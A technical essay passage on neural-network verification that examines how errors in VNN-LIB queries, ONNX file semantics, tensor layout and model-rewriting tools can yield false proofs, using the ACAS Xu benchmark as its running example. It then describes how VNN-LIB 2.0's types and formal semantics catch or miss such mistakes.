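Without input scaling, a distance of 1,500 means 1,500 ranges above the mean, or about 90 million feet, which is more than twice the diameter of the Earth. The network never saw anything similar in training, so the verifier could return either a proof or a counterexample. Converting a counterexample back to physical units would reveal the mistake, but a proof would look normal. If the bounds on θ alone were left unscaled, they would allow angles up to 21.6 degrees instead of 3.4, and a proof would still be valid.

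Swapping the speeds doesn't change Property 3, because both have the scaled bounds 0.3 and 0.5. Testing a query-writing script on Property 3 therefore won't reveal the swap. If the script is then used for Property 1, the same error turns a slow intruder and a fast aircraft into a fast intruder and a slow aircraft.

Such mix-ups are easy to make because the published descriptions list the advisories in different orders. Katz and colleagues introduce them as clear of conflict, weak right, strong right, weak left and strong left. The networks use the order in CAISAR's specification, which is clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A reader who numbered the outputs from the paper's text would take Y_2 for "strong right" when it is "weak right". That mistake would make the encoding of Property 5 wrong but would not affect Property 3, which compares "clear of conflict"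 with all the other advisories.

### Why VNN-LIB 1.0 could not help

Every faulty query above is a well-formed list of constraints on real numbers. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no type system, but even an ordinary one would accept both 1,500 and −0.3035 as real numbers. Catching the missing scaling would require units, or at least a record of which inputs the network accepts, and the format has neither.

The link between the query and the network is also weak. According to Roy and colleagues, variables beginning with X stand for elements of the input and those beginning with Y for elements of the output. X_3 is the aircraft's own speed only because the people who trained the network put that number fourth. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a stricter rule that variable names must match those in the ONNX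 file. That would catch a query for a network with differently named inputs, but not swapped speeds.

For inputs with several dimensions, such as images, the numbering is ambiguous. Demarchi and colleagues allow a single running index and describe it as row-major, which means numbering along each row before moving to the next, but their formula numbers down each column. In a grid of two rows and three columns, X_1 is the second element of the first row according to the text and the first element of the second row according to the formula. An image query could therefore describe the neighbourhood of a photograph flipped along its diagonal. ACAS Xu is unaffected because its five inputs form a flat list.

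The lack of a formal semantics is more serious, because some published explanations contradict the competition's convention that a query describes counterexamples. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the format with a cruise-control network whose acceleration should stay between −3 and 1, and they list those limits as the output constraints. *TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a program that converts VNN-LIB files into a faster format, also explains a sample file as a statement to prove. Anyone who learned the format from either source would leave out the negation every time they ran a competition verifier, and there was no official definition to show them the mistake.

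The format also had no official grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers. According to *TorchVNNLIB*, these parsers behave inconsistently across tools, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers now use incompatible variants of the language. A file that is correct for one verifier can therefore be wrong for another. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a formal grammar, a formal semantics and shared parsers. Languages such as Vehicle generate queries automatically, which removes much of the hand work.

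### Mistakes in print

There are few well-documented cases of a wrong ACAS Xu query producing a false proof. This is mildly reassuring, since several groups have translated the properties separately and obtained the same bounds for Property 3. But it is weak evidence that the queries are correct, because a wrong query that comes back unsatisfiable attracts no attention.

Smaller discrepancies are easy to find in the material that people copy from:

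- For Property 4, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives intruder speeds of 0 to 400 feet per second, whereas Katz and colleagues have 700 to 800. The two ranges don't overlap, so a query written from the MathWorks table would prove nothing about the original property.
- The other MathWorks tutorial explains that network file names contain the index of the time to loss of separation, followed by the index of the previous advisory. Its own example has them in the opposite order, which matches the numbering in *Reluplex*. A user who followed the explanation would often verify the wrong network.
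- CAISAR's specification uses 19791.0 as the mean distance instead of 19791.091. This shifts the region for Property 3 by about 3 centimetres and leaves a strip of that width unproved.
- Demarchi and colleagues give the cruise-control limits as −3 to 1 in their formula and −1 to 3 in the sentence that explains it. The second version would forbid hard braking and allow hard acceleration.
- *TorchVNNLIB* rewrites X_0 ≥ −1 as −1 + X_0 ≥ 0, which actually means X_0 ≥ 1. Combined with the upper bound of 1 in the same example, this would shrink the whole interval to a single point. The slip may exist only in the explanation, because the program stores input bounds separately.

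The choice of networks can also change while the query stays the same. Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for 42 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away. The competition runs the property on all 45, and MathWorks finds it violated on exactly those three. Their outputs are probably sensible, since two aircraft that will stay at different heights for another minute don't urgently need to turn. The exception was part of the requirement, but VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to record it.

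In the clearest documented case, the error was in the requirement itself. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples led people to reconsider Property 2. The lopsided heading bound in Property 3 makes that property easier to prove, so no counterexample has drawn attention to the bound. Both CAISAR and DNNV reproduce it unchanged.

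## The ONNX network file: which function is being verified

Even a perfect query for Property 3 refers to its network only through the variables X_0 to X_4 and Y_0 to Y_4. The ONNX file defines the calculation that connects them. Cordeiro and colleagues write f for the trained network and f* for its ONNX translation, and point out that verifiers prove properties of f*. The verifier then translates the file into its own constraints, which define a third function. A certificate applies to the trained network only if all three functions agree.

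### What the file holds

An ONNX file describes a calculation as a graph. Each node applies one operator, such as multiplication or ReLU, to named inputs and gives the result a new name. The inputs and results are tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. The weights are tensors too, and ONNX calls them initializers. In simplified form, the file for the one-weight network y = ReLU(2x) looks like this:

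```
opset        13
input        x
initializer  w = 2
node         Mul(x, w) -> z
node         Relu(z)   -> y
output       y
```

The definitions of `Mul` and `Relu` are in separate documents, not in the file, and the opset number identifies which version to use. The ONNX specification describes a machine-readable format for operator sets but notes that no known implementation processes it. Programmers therefore read the documentation and write an import rule for each operator by hand.

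A verifier's importer goes through the nodes in order and applies these rules. Here the two nodes become the equation for z and the ReLU relation. A convolution, the standard operator for images, slides a small grid of weights across the image, so its rule must produce a separate weighted sum for each position.

Verifiers support only part of the ONNX format. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 ONNX operators, and CAISAR's internal representation supports a subset of opset 13. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) compared several tools and found that Marabou handled 12 operators and nnenum 15. Limited support is safe if the importer rejects operators it cannot handle, but it is a much bigger problem if the importer accepts an operator and translates it wrongly.

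Two features of the format also make it harder to tie a certificate to its files with a hash. First, large weights may be in a separate file, and a checksum for that file is optional, so a hash of the main file alone might not identify the weights. Second, an initializer may have the same name as one of the graph's inputs. It is then only a default, and the software that runs the network may let the caller replace it. If w in the example above were also listed as an input, a proof for w = 2 would not cover a caller who passes w = 3.

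### Where two readers can disagree

When Cordeiro and colleagues looked up the convolution operator in 2024, they found a single sentence of prose about what it computes and no proper mathematical definition. Other entries referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. Two competent programmers can fill such gaps differently. These small calculations each have two plausible results:

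| Convention | Calculation | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| padding | slide the weights (1, −1) along (1, 2, 3), with one extra zero to keep the length | zero at the end: (−1, −1, 3) | zero at the start: (−1, −1, −1) |
| broadcasting | add (10, 20) to [[1, 2], [3, 4]] | to each row: [[11, 22], [13, 24]] | to each column: [[11, 12], [23, 24]] |
| default axis | softmax of four zeros in a 1×2×2 tensor | over all four: 0.25 each | over the last axis: 0.5 each |
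| order of addition | 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic | left to right: 0 | large numbers first: 1 |

Both readings give a result of the same shape, so a check on shapes would find nothing wrong.

The meaning of Softmax, in the third row, depends on the opset number. Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If a file didn't specify an axis, opset 12 grouped everything after the first dimension together, whereas opset 13 uses only the last dimension. A verifier whose importer ignores the opset number could therefore prove that no output exceeds 0.3 when the real outputs are 0.5. The specification forbids later opsets from changing the meaning of a stable operator, but in practice ONNX has kept the name and published a new definition under a higher number. Roy and colleagues describe ONNX's semantics as informal and constantly evolving, which is why VNN-LIB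 2.0 uses the opset number to select a network theory, a list of definitions that gives the query its meaning.

The last row has no correct answer because ONNX deliberately leaves the method of execution open, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on its order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that the same ONNX network may give inconsistent results on different software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues made the competition's verdicts reproducible by fixing one version of ONNX Runtime, the program that runs the networks. They acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid on one implementation and invalid on another.

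### The same four numbers in two orders

Tensor layout causes a simpler failure that doesn't involve rounding. Many networks flatten a grid into a list before the first layer of weights. For example, the input could be [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the weights (0, 1, −1, 0).

- Flattened by rows, the input is (1, 2, 3, 4), and the output is 2 − 3 = −1.
- Flattened by columns, it is (1, 3, 2, 4), and the output is 3 − 2 = +1.

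Suppose the network was trained on inputs flattened by rows, and the claim is that its output is positive whenever every entry is within 0.1 of this grid. The true output lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so the claim fails at every such input. A verifier whose importer flattens by columns computes a range of 0.8 to 1.2 instead. It can emit a valid certificate, and the checker will accept it.

Ordinary tests may miss this mistake. The network subtracts the lower-left entry from the upper-right one, and the faulty version does the reverse, so both return 0 on a uniform test image or any grid that is symmetric about its diagonal. A second mistake can also hide the first. If the query numbers the grid down its columns, as in the formula of Demarchi and colleagues, the importer accidentally restores the right order, but it still fails on the next correct query.

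ONNX's specification defines a tensor as a list of values and a shape, but doesn't define the order in which the values fill the shape. In practice, tools follow NumPy and PyTorch, which store rows first. MATLAB stores columns first, and two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and CORA, are MATLAB programs. Their importers have to convert between the two conventions, though nothing suggests that either tool gets the order wrong.

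### What ONNX's own checks promise

ONNX comes with a model checker, but it may not catch these problems. According to the project's security assurance case (ONNX, 2026), the checker works on a best-effort basis, and a model that passes may still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a file doesn't run the checker, so users have to call it themselves. The project aims for memory-safe parsing, meaning that a malicious file should not be able to make the software read or overwrite memory it has no right to access.

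The memory-safety promise extends to the utilities that update a model to a newer version, but the document doesn't promise that the updated model computes the same function. This is normal for a security document, which is mainly about attackers, but it means a passing check gives a verification engineer very little assurance about which function the file encodes. A file with the weight 20 instead of 2 is still valid ONNX. In the flattening example, the file can be correct, since the mistake is in the program that reads it.

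### Rewriting before the search begins

The network may also go through several rewrites before a verifier starts work.

| Rewrite | What it must preserve | Proof that it does |
|---|---|---|
| export from the training framework | the output for every input | none known for the usual exporters |
| simplification | the output for every input | simple algebra, but none known for the code |
| merging networks into one file | each network's own output | none known |
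| folding the property into the network | whether a violation exists | an informal argument |

As with encoding errors, only lost counterexamples endanger a proof, so the requirements in the table are stricter than necessary.

Some layers behave differently during training, so exporting a network in the wrong mode puts a different function in the file. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean, lists this mistake among common bugs, along with unintended broadcasting, padding conventions and layout assumptions. Such bugs are dangerous for verification because the model still loads and runs even though the property under test has changed.

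A typical simplification removes batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using averages from training. If the previous layer computes z = wx + b, batch normalisation turns z into

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where all the Greek letters are constants after training. The result is still a weighted sum, so a single layer can do both jobs:

w′ = γw/√(σ² + ε) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

With w = 2, b = 0, μ = 1, σ² + ε = 4, γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the two layers become 2x − 0.5. If the code didn't subtract μ, it would produce 2x + 0.5, and every output would be too high by 1.

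Shriver and colleagues built this and six other simplifications into DNNV so that verifiers that don't support batch normalisation could handle networks that use it. Their definition of a simplification requires N(x) = N′(x) for every x. Together with DNNV's other translations, the simplifications raised the share of existing benchmarks that the verifiers could run from 30% to 74%. Every proof on the newly supported benchmarks therefore depends on the correctness of both DNNV's Python code and the verifier. DNNV runs each counterexample through the network to check that it is real, but this check can't detect a false proof.

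The algebra is exact only for real numbers, since the combined layer rounds differently from the original two. *TensorRight* (Arora et al., 2025) automatically verifies similar rewrite rules for XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. *Axon* (2026) adapts the method to check its own transformations with an automated solver, for tensors of unspecified size with real-number entries. The same approach could presumably cover a verifier's simplifications, but it would not account for the rounding differences.

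Merging two networks into one file became common practice because a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer to only one network, even when the goal is to compare two. ONNX nodes refer to their weights by name, and two networks exported by the same script are likely to use the same names. If a merge keeps only one of two tensors called `w`, both halves use identical weights, and a verifier can easily prove that they agree on every input, even if the original networks don't. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query refer to several networks, so merging is no longer necessary.

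A network can also be rewritten after the verdict is known. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses a tool called onnx2c to translate competition benchmarks into C programs, so that it can study verification with floating-point arithmetic. According to the paper, the original verdicts are no longer guaranteed after translation, and it could recover only those with a counterexample.

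### Folding the property into the network

Some verifiers accept only one kind of query, such as whether a classifier always gives the same label. DNNV supports these verifiers by adding layers that classify the network's original output as a violation or not. DNNV's documentation page *Property Reduction* gives the example of DroNet, a network that steers a drone. The property is that if the predicted probability of a collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle stays within 5 degrees either way.

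DNNV first negates the property. A violation has a low collision probability and an angle either below −5 or above 5 degrees, which gives two problems. For each, DNNV writes the output constraints as inequalities and adds one ReLU neuron per inequality. Each neuron is 0 if the output meets its inequality and positive otherwise. A final layer sums these neurons to give the score for "no violation", and the score for "violation" is always 0.

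In the one-weight network, the claim that y is at least 0.5 is violated when y < 0.5. DNNV would replace this condition with y ≤ c, where c is the largest number below 0.5 that the computer can represent. The new neuron is h = ReLU(y − c), and the property becomes h > 0 for every allowed x. At x = 0.15, y is 0.3 and h is 0, so the new property fails, as does the original claim.

DNNV's treatment of the strict inequality leaves out any y between c and 0.5. This doesn't matter if y is computed in the same floating-point arithmetic, but a verifier that reasons about exact real numbers could miss a counterexample in that gap, which is about 0.00000003 wide in 32-bit arithmetic. Marabou replaces y < 0.5 with y ≤ 0.5, which may admit a false counterexample at y = 0.5 but doesn't exclude any real ones.

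The other detail is how the verifier treats ties. The score for "no violation" is a sum of ReLUs and can never be negative, while the score for "violation" is fixed at 0, so every violation is a tie. The documentation correctly requires the first score to be strictly higher. A verifier that instead looked for an input where the wrong class scores strictly higher than the right one, a common way to define misclassification, would never find one and would report "unsatisfiable" for every network and every property. DNNV supports 13 verifiers, so its translators have to preserve the documentation's strict inequality for each one.

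Folding also makes the query less informative, because the 5 degrees and the 0.1 become constants inside the enlarged network and the query only compares two scores. A proof checker that validates the certificate against the query would confirm that comparison but would confirm nothing about the drone.

Agate, a verifier that David Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, takes the idea further by combining the network and all the subproblems into a single model that expresses whether the query has a solution. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Agate's VNN-LIB parser did not yet support strict inequalities, and a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples made some of them invalid. A bug in the folding step that caused violations to be lost would have been much harder to spot.

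### How often translations go wrong

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the ONNX Optimizer, the official tool for simplifying ONNX files. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran it on 130 models from the official ONNX collection and compared the outputs of the original and optimised versions on standard datasets. When the outputs differed or the tool crashed, they applied its 47 rewriting passes one at a time to find which one caused the problem.

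With default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 cases (9.2%). The outputs changed for 34 models (26%), including 28 of the 93 image classifiers. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them new, which affected nine of the passes as well as the optimizer's general machinery. Twelve caused crashes, which are annoying but can't lead to a false proof. Only two changed the models' outputs:

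- The optimizer silently upgraded older files to a newer version of the ONNX format.
- The pass that folds batch normalisation into a convolution sometimes inserted several nodes that spelled out the formula instead of adjusting the weights.

The second is the same simplification that DNNV performs, in a widely used tool.

The effects were mostly small. The top-ranked label never changed, and for many classifiers the ten best labels differed for 0.02% of images, or about one of the 5,500 tested. Some of these differences could be near-ties that a different rounding order would flip. The worst cases are harder to explain that way. One version of the image classifier ResNet50 had a different top ten for 13% of images, and for the object detector YOLOv3 the average overlap between old and new boxes fell to about 85%.

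An unchanged top label on test images is reassuring for ordinary use, but a proof must also cover inputs near the decision boundary. Many properties also concern the network's output scores. ACAS Xu's Property 1, for example, uses a threshold of 1,500.

ONNX Runtime has had bugs too, which matters because the competition uses it to judge counterexamples. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) generated test networks automatically for two weeks and found 56 previously unknown bugs, 16 in ONNX Runtime and the rest in the compiler TVM. Developers have confirmed 42 of them, including 33 in optimisations. *NNSmith* (2022) found 72 bugs with a similar method, 17 of which gave wrong results instead of crashing. It also found ten bugs in PyTorch's ONNX exporter.

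The best numbers on export itself come from an older study. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined 200 failures in the exporters for TensorFlow and PyTorch. About three quarters arose in the conversion of individual nodes. Of the 200 failures, 56% were crashes and 33% produced a wrong model. The true share of wrong models is probably higher, because a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong model.

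None of these figures is an error rate for verifiers. Verifiers' importers handle far fewer operators, which should mean fewer mistakes, but they have had much less testing of this kind. Their mistakes may also be harder to notice, because a verifier's user may never see what the importer computed, whereas an ordinary user of ONNX Runtime sees the network's outputs every day.

### A safety profile for ONNX

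Cordeiro and colleagues mentioned a new working group, which they called "still embryonic", that might address ONNX's lack of rigour. The group, SONNX (Safe ONNX), has since produced its first formal results. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, and the Portuguese company Critical Software. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn describes the aim as a profile of ONNX that meets industrial safety requirements without diverging from the standard. A profile is a restricted version, so a file that follows it remains an ordinary ONNX file.

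The most concrete output is the code and proofs behind *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper at the AI verification symposium SAIV 2026. The paper covers a subset of operators, including addition, sigmoid (a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), convolution and matrix multiplication, and includes a specification of a small logistic regression network.

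For each operator, the group writes an informal document with a description in words, a mathematical definition, examples, and the restrictions that ONNX and the SONNX profile place on the inputs. From this document, the group derives two formal versions in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. The abstract version gives the operator's mathematical meaning, while the concrete version is a step-by-step program that works on arrays as C does. Why3 then generates C code from the concrete version.

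The main theorem for an operator is that the concrete program refines the abstract definition, meaning it always computes a result the definition allows. The shared tensor library also defines a row-major layout, which puts the entry in row i and column j of a 2×2 grid (counting from 0) at position 2i + j. The weights (0, 1, −1, 0) can therefore only give −1 for the earlier example. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the SAIV paper also shows how to use these definitions to prove properties of networks, such as robustness.

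A second paper, for the OVERLAY 2026 workshop, covers whole ONNX graphs. Its abstract semantics leaves the order of execution partly open, since nodes that don't depend on each other can run in either order. The group proved that its concrete implementation is deterministic and agrees with that semantics.

These proofs have their own trusted computing base, which includes Why3, the automated solvers that discharge most of the proof steps, the rules that turn Why3 programs into C, and the C compiler. The informal document also has to match the abstract definition, and only a human reader can judge whether it does. A student project at HASLab, a software laboratory at the University of Minho, is separately using the analysis tool Frama-C to check the generated C for problems such as out-of-bounds memory access and integer overflow. Some of the project's goals are still incomplete.

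The verified operators run a network, but a verifier needs constraints that describe one, so a verified importer would require a further proof connecting the two. Until then, importers could be tested in the way Critical Software proposes for faster implementations, using the verified implementation as a trusted reference. A tester could fix the input in the verifier's constraints to a single point, solve for the output and compare it with the reference. For the input [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the constraints from a column-first importer would give +1 and the reference would give −1. The verifier ACT already compares sample runs with its computed bounds to detect errors in its own code, but this catches an import error only if the runs start from the original ONNX file.

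## VNN-LIB 2.0: a query language with a formal meaning

Proving that an importer reads its files correctly requires a definition of what the files mean, and VNN-LIB 1.0 had no such definition. In July 2025, Daggitt asked verifier developers for feedback on a replacement, whose formal semantics was still unfinished, in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025). Version 2.0 came out that December, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in 2026. Version 2.0 gives every well-formed query a precise mathematical meaning, provided that someone also supplies a precise meaning for ONNX.

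### A query about something outside itself

SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose solvers such as cvc5, was the obvious model for the new standard. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, so for the one-weight network it would include the formula y = max(2x, 0). A VNN-LIB query has only the variables x and y, and the formula is in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues defend this separation because it lets verifiers work on the same file that engineers deploy. But the query has no formal meaning until somebody defines what the ONNX file computes. ONNX has no formal semantics, and even if it did, every new release could require a new version of VNN-LIB.

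VNN-LIB 2.0 solves this by making the network format a parameter. A network theory, written Ψ, is a list of definitions that a format must supply before a query has a meaning. The rules of VNN-LIB 2.0 refer to Ψ wherever they need something from ONNX, so they can be complete even though nobody has supplied the definitions in Ψ.

| Part of Ψ | What somebody must define | For the one-weight network |
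|---|---|---|
| syntax | number types, tensors, models, names for intermediate results, and which results are final outputs | the type float32, the model file, the names z and y, with y as the final output |
| typing judgements | whether a numeral belongs to a number type, whether a tensor or model has a given type, whether a model contains a given intermediate result, and whether two models have the same structure | the model takes one float32 and returns one float32 |
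| meaning functions | the values of each number type, the numbers in each tensor, the function that computes each result, and the arithmetic and comparison operations | z is 2x and y is max(2x, 0), both with 32-bit rounding |

Each ONNX opset would have its own theory. The query file deliberately omits the opset, so the verifier has to read it from the ONNX file. A query's meaning can therefore change without any edit to the query file. In the earlier Softmax example, changing the ONNX file's opset number from 12 to 13 changes the outputs from 0.25 to 0.5, and a proof that no output exceeds 0.3 would no longer apply.

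For now, a verifier should stop with an error if a query involves files with different opsets. Comparing an old network with a retrained one may therefore require upgrading the old file first, which adds another unproved rewrite.

A theory doesn't have to be sensible, either. Roy and colleagues expect one to accept 1.1 as a float64 and reject it as an int32, but they don't require this. The standard also leaves open whether a theory describes ONNX correctly.

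### Property 3 in the new language

Suppose the ACAS Xu network file takes a flat list of five numbers and returns another. The query for Property 3 then looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.303532))
(assert (<= X[0] -0.298552))
; eight more bounds, on X[1] to X[4]

(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
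(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

In plain English, this version 2.0 query reads roughly as follows. Let `acas` be a network that takes five 32-bit floating-point numbers, X, and returns five more, Y. Is there an X whose first entry lies between −0.303532 and −0.298552, whose other entries lie within their own bounds, and for which the first entry of Y is no greater than any of the others?

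The name `acas` is only a label, which the user links to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The square brackets after a type give the tensor's shape. For a tensor of shape [2,3], X[0,1] is always the entry in row 0 and column 1, which removes the old ambiguity about whether to number a grid's entries by row or by column.

The formal semantics follows the same reading. Let N be the query's network declarations, A its assertions and M the ONNX models that the user supplies. For any candidate input X, the theory's meaning functions compute all the declared outputs. Together with X itself, these form the environment Δ(N, M, X), which is a list of values for every variable in the query. Each assertion is then either true or false. The meaning of the query q is

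⟦q⟧(M) = there is an X such that every assertion in A is true in Δ(N, M, X).

The query is satisfiable if this statement is true and unsatisfiable if it is false. This definition would have helped anyone who learned version 1.0 from the cruise-control example. That example listed the permitted accelerations as output constraints, so under the definition its query is satisfiable if the network outputs a permitted acceleration for at least one input.

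The language has "and" and "or" but no "not" and no "for all". The author therefore still has to negate the property by hand.

### What the type checker catches

The typing rules determine which queries are well formed. They use a context Γ, which lists the declared networks. Two rules do most of the work:

- **Comparisons.** If Γ gives a and b the same number type τ, then `(<= a b)` is well formed. The same rule covers `<`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`.
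- **Indices.** If Γ contains a variable v with type τ and shape [s₁, …, sₙ], then v[l₁, …, lₙ] has type τ, provided that every lᵢ is less than sᵢ.

Indices start at zero, so X[4] is the last entry of X and X[5] is an error. The number of indices must also match the number of dimensions. The comparison rule allows no automatic type conversion, even where it would be safe, so a query cannot compare a float16 with a float32.

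Constants get their type from the variables around them. A comparison without any variable, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, therefore has no type, and the checker rejects it. As a side effect, the checker also rejects the most obvious impossible query, `(<= 1.0 0.0)`, but it accepts the equally impossible `(< X[0] X[0])`.

Here is how the rules treat some plausible slips in the query for Property 3, assuming a sensible theory:

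| Slip | Verdict | Reason or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| X[5] written for X[4] | rejected | index out of range |
| X[0,4] written for X[4] | rejected | two indices for one dimension |
| X declared as int32 | rejected | −0.303532 is not an integer |
| X declared with shape [6] | rejected if no index is wrong and the checker has the ONNX file | the file takes five numbers |
| distance bounds left in feet | accepted | 1500.0 is a valid float32 |
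| lower and upper bounds exchanged | accepted | unsatisfiable for every network |
| output constraints not negated | accepted | describes inputs at which the network behaves correctly |
| X[3] and X[4] exchanged | accepted | both speeds have the same type |

The mistakes that pass type checking are more dangerous than those it rejects, because a wrong index would probably have crashed some tool anyway. The new types can't detect that the bounds are written in feet, because Ψ's number types come from the network format and ONNX has no type for feet.

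Networks with several inputs bring a new risk. VNN-LIB 2.0 matches the declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by their order and ignores their names. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a network takes an image of shape [1,3,224,224] and some metadata of shape [1,10]. If somebody declares these in the wrong order, the shapes clash and the checker reports an error. But suppose a collision-avoidance network takes the two speeds as separate inputs of the same shape:

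```
(declare-input own_speed      float32 [1])
(declare-input intruder_speed float32 [1])
```

If the ONNX file lists the intruder's speed first, `own_speed` refers to that speed. The checker accepts this, and the descriptive names make the mistake harder for a human reader to notice. The stricter rule that Demarchi and colleagues gave for version 1.0 required names to match, so it would have caught the mistake if the file used the same names. Roy and colleagues dropped that requirement so that users do not have to rewrite a query when a new export changes the names in the file. But a new export that swaps two similar inputs will go unnoticed. A check that warned about mismatched names without rejecting the query would give most of the benefit of both approaches.

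A query can also declare a variable for a hidden layer's intermediate result, but here its author must give the result's name in the ONNX file. Renaming the result would usually produce an error.

### Keeping the feet in the query

Assertions may contain addition, subtraction and multiplication, which allows a partial remedy for the scaling problem. The network's distance input is (ρ − 19791.091)/60261, so ρ equals 60261 · X[0] + 19791.091. An author can therefore write the lower bound of Property 3 as

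```
(assert (>= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0]) 19791.091) 1500.0))
```

and an aviation engineer can recognise the 1,500 feet. The scaling constants may still be wrong, but they are at least visible, and a reviewer can compare them with the deployed software. The author has to repeat the expression in every bound, because VNN-LIB has no way to declare a separate variable for ρ. All variables belong to a network.

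Roy and colleagues say version 1.0 already had these operators, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it couldn't express. In practice, people often changed the network instead of using them. One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, checks whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. Its proposers could not put this comparison in the query, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, plus a layer that computes the linear function. Version 2.0 can express the comparison as an ordinary assertion about the original network. It still has no trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf still needs the sines and cosines inside its network.

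Verifiers won't all support every feature, so each one that conforms to the standard has a `supports` command that reports its capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs every registered verifier, runs this command and publishes the result, so users can search for a tool that handles, say, polynomial arithmetic and convolutions. The entries are the developers' own descriptions of their tools, not test results. Still, a verifier that rejects a query it can't handle is much safer than one that misreads it.

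### Two copies of one network

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never give a smaller output. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output y1 float32 [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  x2 float32 [1])
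  (declare-output y2 float32 [1]))

(assert (<= x1[0] x2[0]))
(assert (> y1[0] y2[0]))
```

With the version line added, this is a complete query. For the one-weight network it is unsatisfiable, because ReLU(2x) never falls as x rises.

The line `(equal-to f)` means that f and g must use the same model file, not just compute the same function. The alternative, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. It requires matching shapes but allows different number types. Both declarations mainly help with speed, because a verifier can reuse results about one network when it analyses the other. Neither may refer to a network that itself contains such a declaration, which keeps the dependencies simple.

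They also catch some mistakes. If a user supplies two different files for f and g, the checker rejects them. But nothing in the language prevents the worse mistake of supplying the same file twice when the networks should differ. If an engineer wants to prove that a retrained network agrees with the original but supplies the original file twice, `isomorphic-to` is satisfied, because any reasonable definition of "same structure" makes a network isomorphic to itself. The verifier then proves that the original agrees with itself. A careless merge of two ONNX files could produce the same false proof. A declaration that two networks must differ would prevent this mistake.

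The ban on conversions also complicates comparing a network with a compressed version that uses lower precision. If the original returns float32 and the compressed network returns float16, no assertion may compare their outputs directly. Either the compressed network has to convert its result back to float32, or the query has to use the type `real`.

### Permission to ignore rounding

Roy and colleagues didn't want to exclude the many verifiers that reason about exact real numbers, so they require the query's author to authorise the approximation. An author who declares every input and output as `real` permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. A query can't mix `real` with other types.

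Formally, this needs only a new theory, Ψ_ℝ, built from any existing theory Ψ. It has the same models as Ψ, but its only number type is `real`, and its meaning functions treat each model as a function on real numbers. The number types in the ONNX file no longer matter, but the shapes still do. The other rules of the language stay the same.

A contrived network shows how much can depend on this. It adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. The claim is that the output is at least 1 whenever the input is between 1 and 2.

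| Declared type | Output for inputs from 1 to 2 | Query 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, y < 1 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | the input itself | unsatisfiable | holds |
| float32 | 0 | satisfiable | fails |

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 or 2 has no effect. Rounding errors in trained networks are usually far smaller, but they can still matter because a verifier looks for the worst input in a region, and many properties hold only by a small margin.

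The permission therefore changes the final claim, because an unsatisfiable `real` query supports a claim about an idealised network. Extending that claim to the deployed network requires a bound on the effect of rounding. For example, if rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001 in the region of interest, a proof that the idealised output is at least 0.501 implies that the deployed output is at least 0.5. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no place to record such a bound, so it has to be justified separately.

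Satisfiable answers become slightly weaker too. A counterexample to a `real` query may contain a number such as 1/3, which float32 cannot represent exactly. Running the network on it then requires rounding, which may remove the violation.

Stating the number type in the query is still a clear improvement, because under version 1.0 a reader could not tell whether the proof covered rounding. Readers can also use the type to see which certificates fit. The theorem about the Imandra checker concerns exact solutions of equations, so a Marabou certificate can support a `real` query but would need the extra argument about rounding to support a float32 query.

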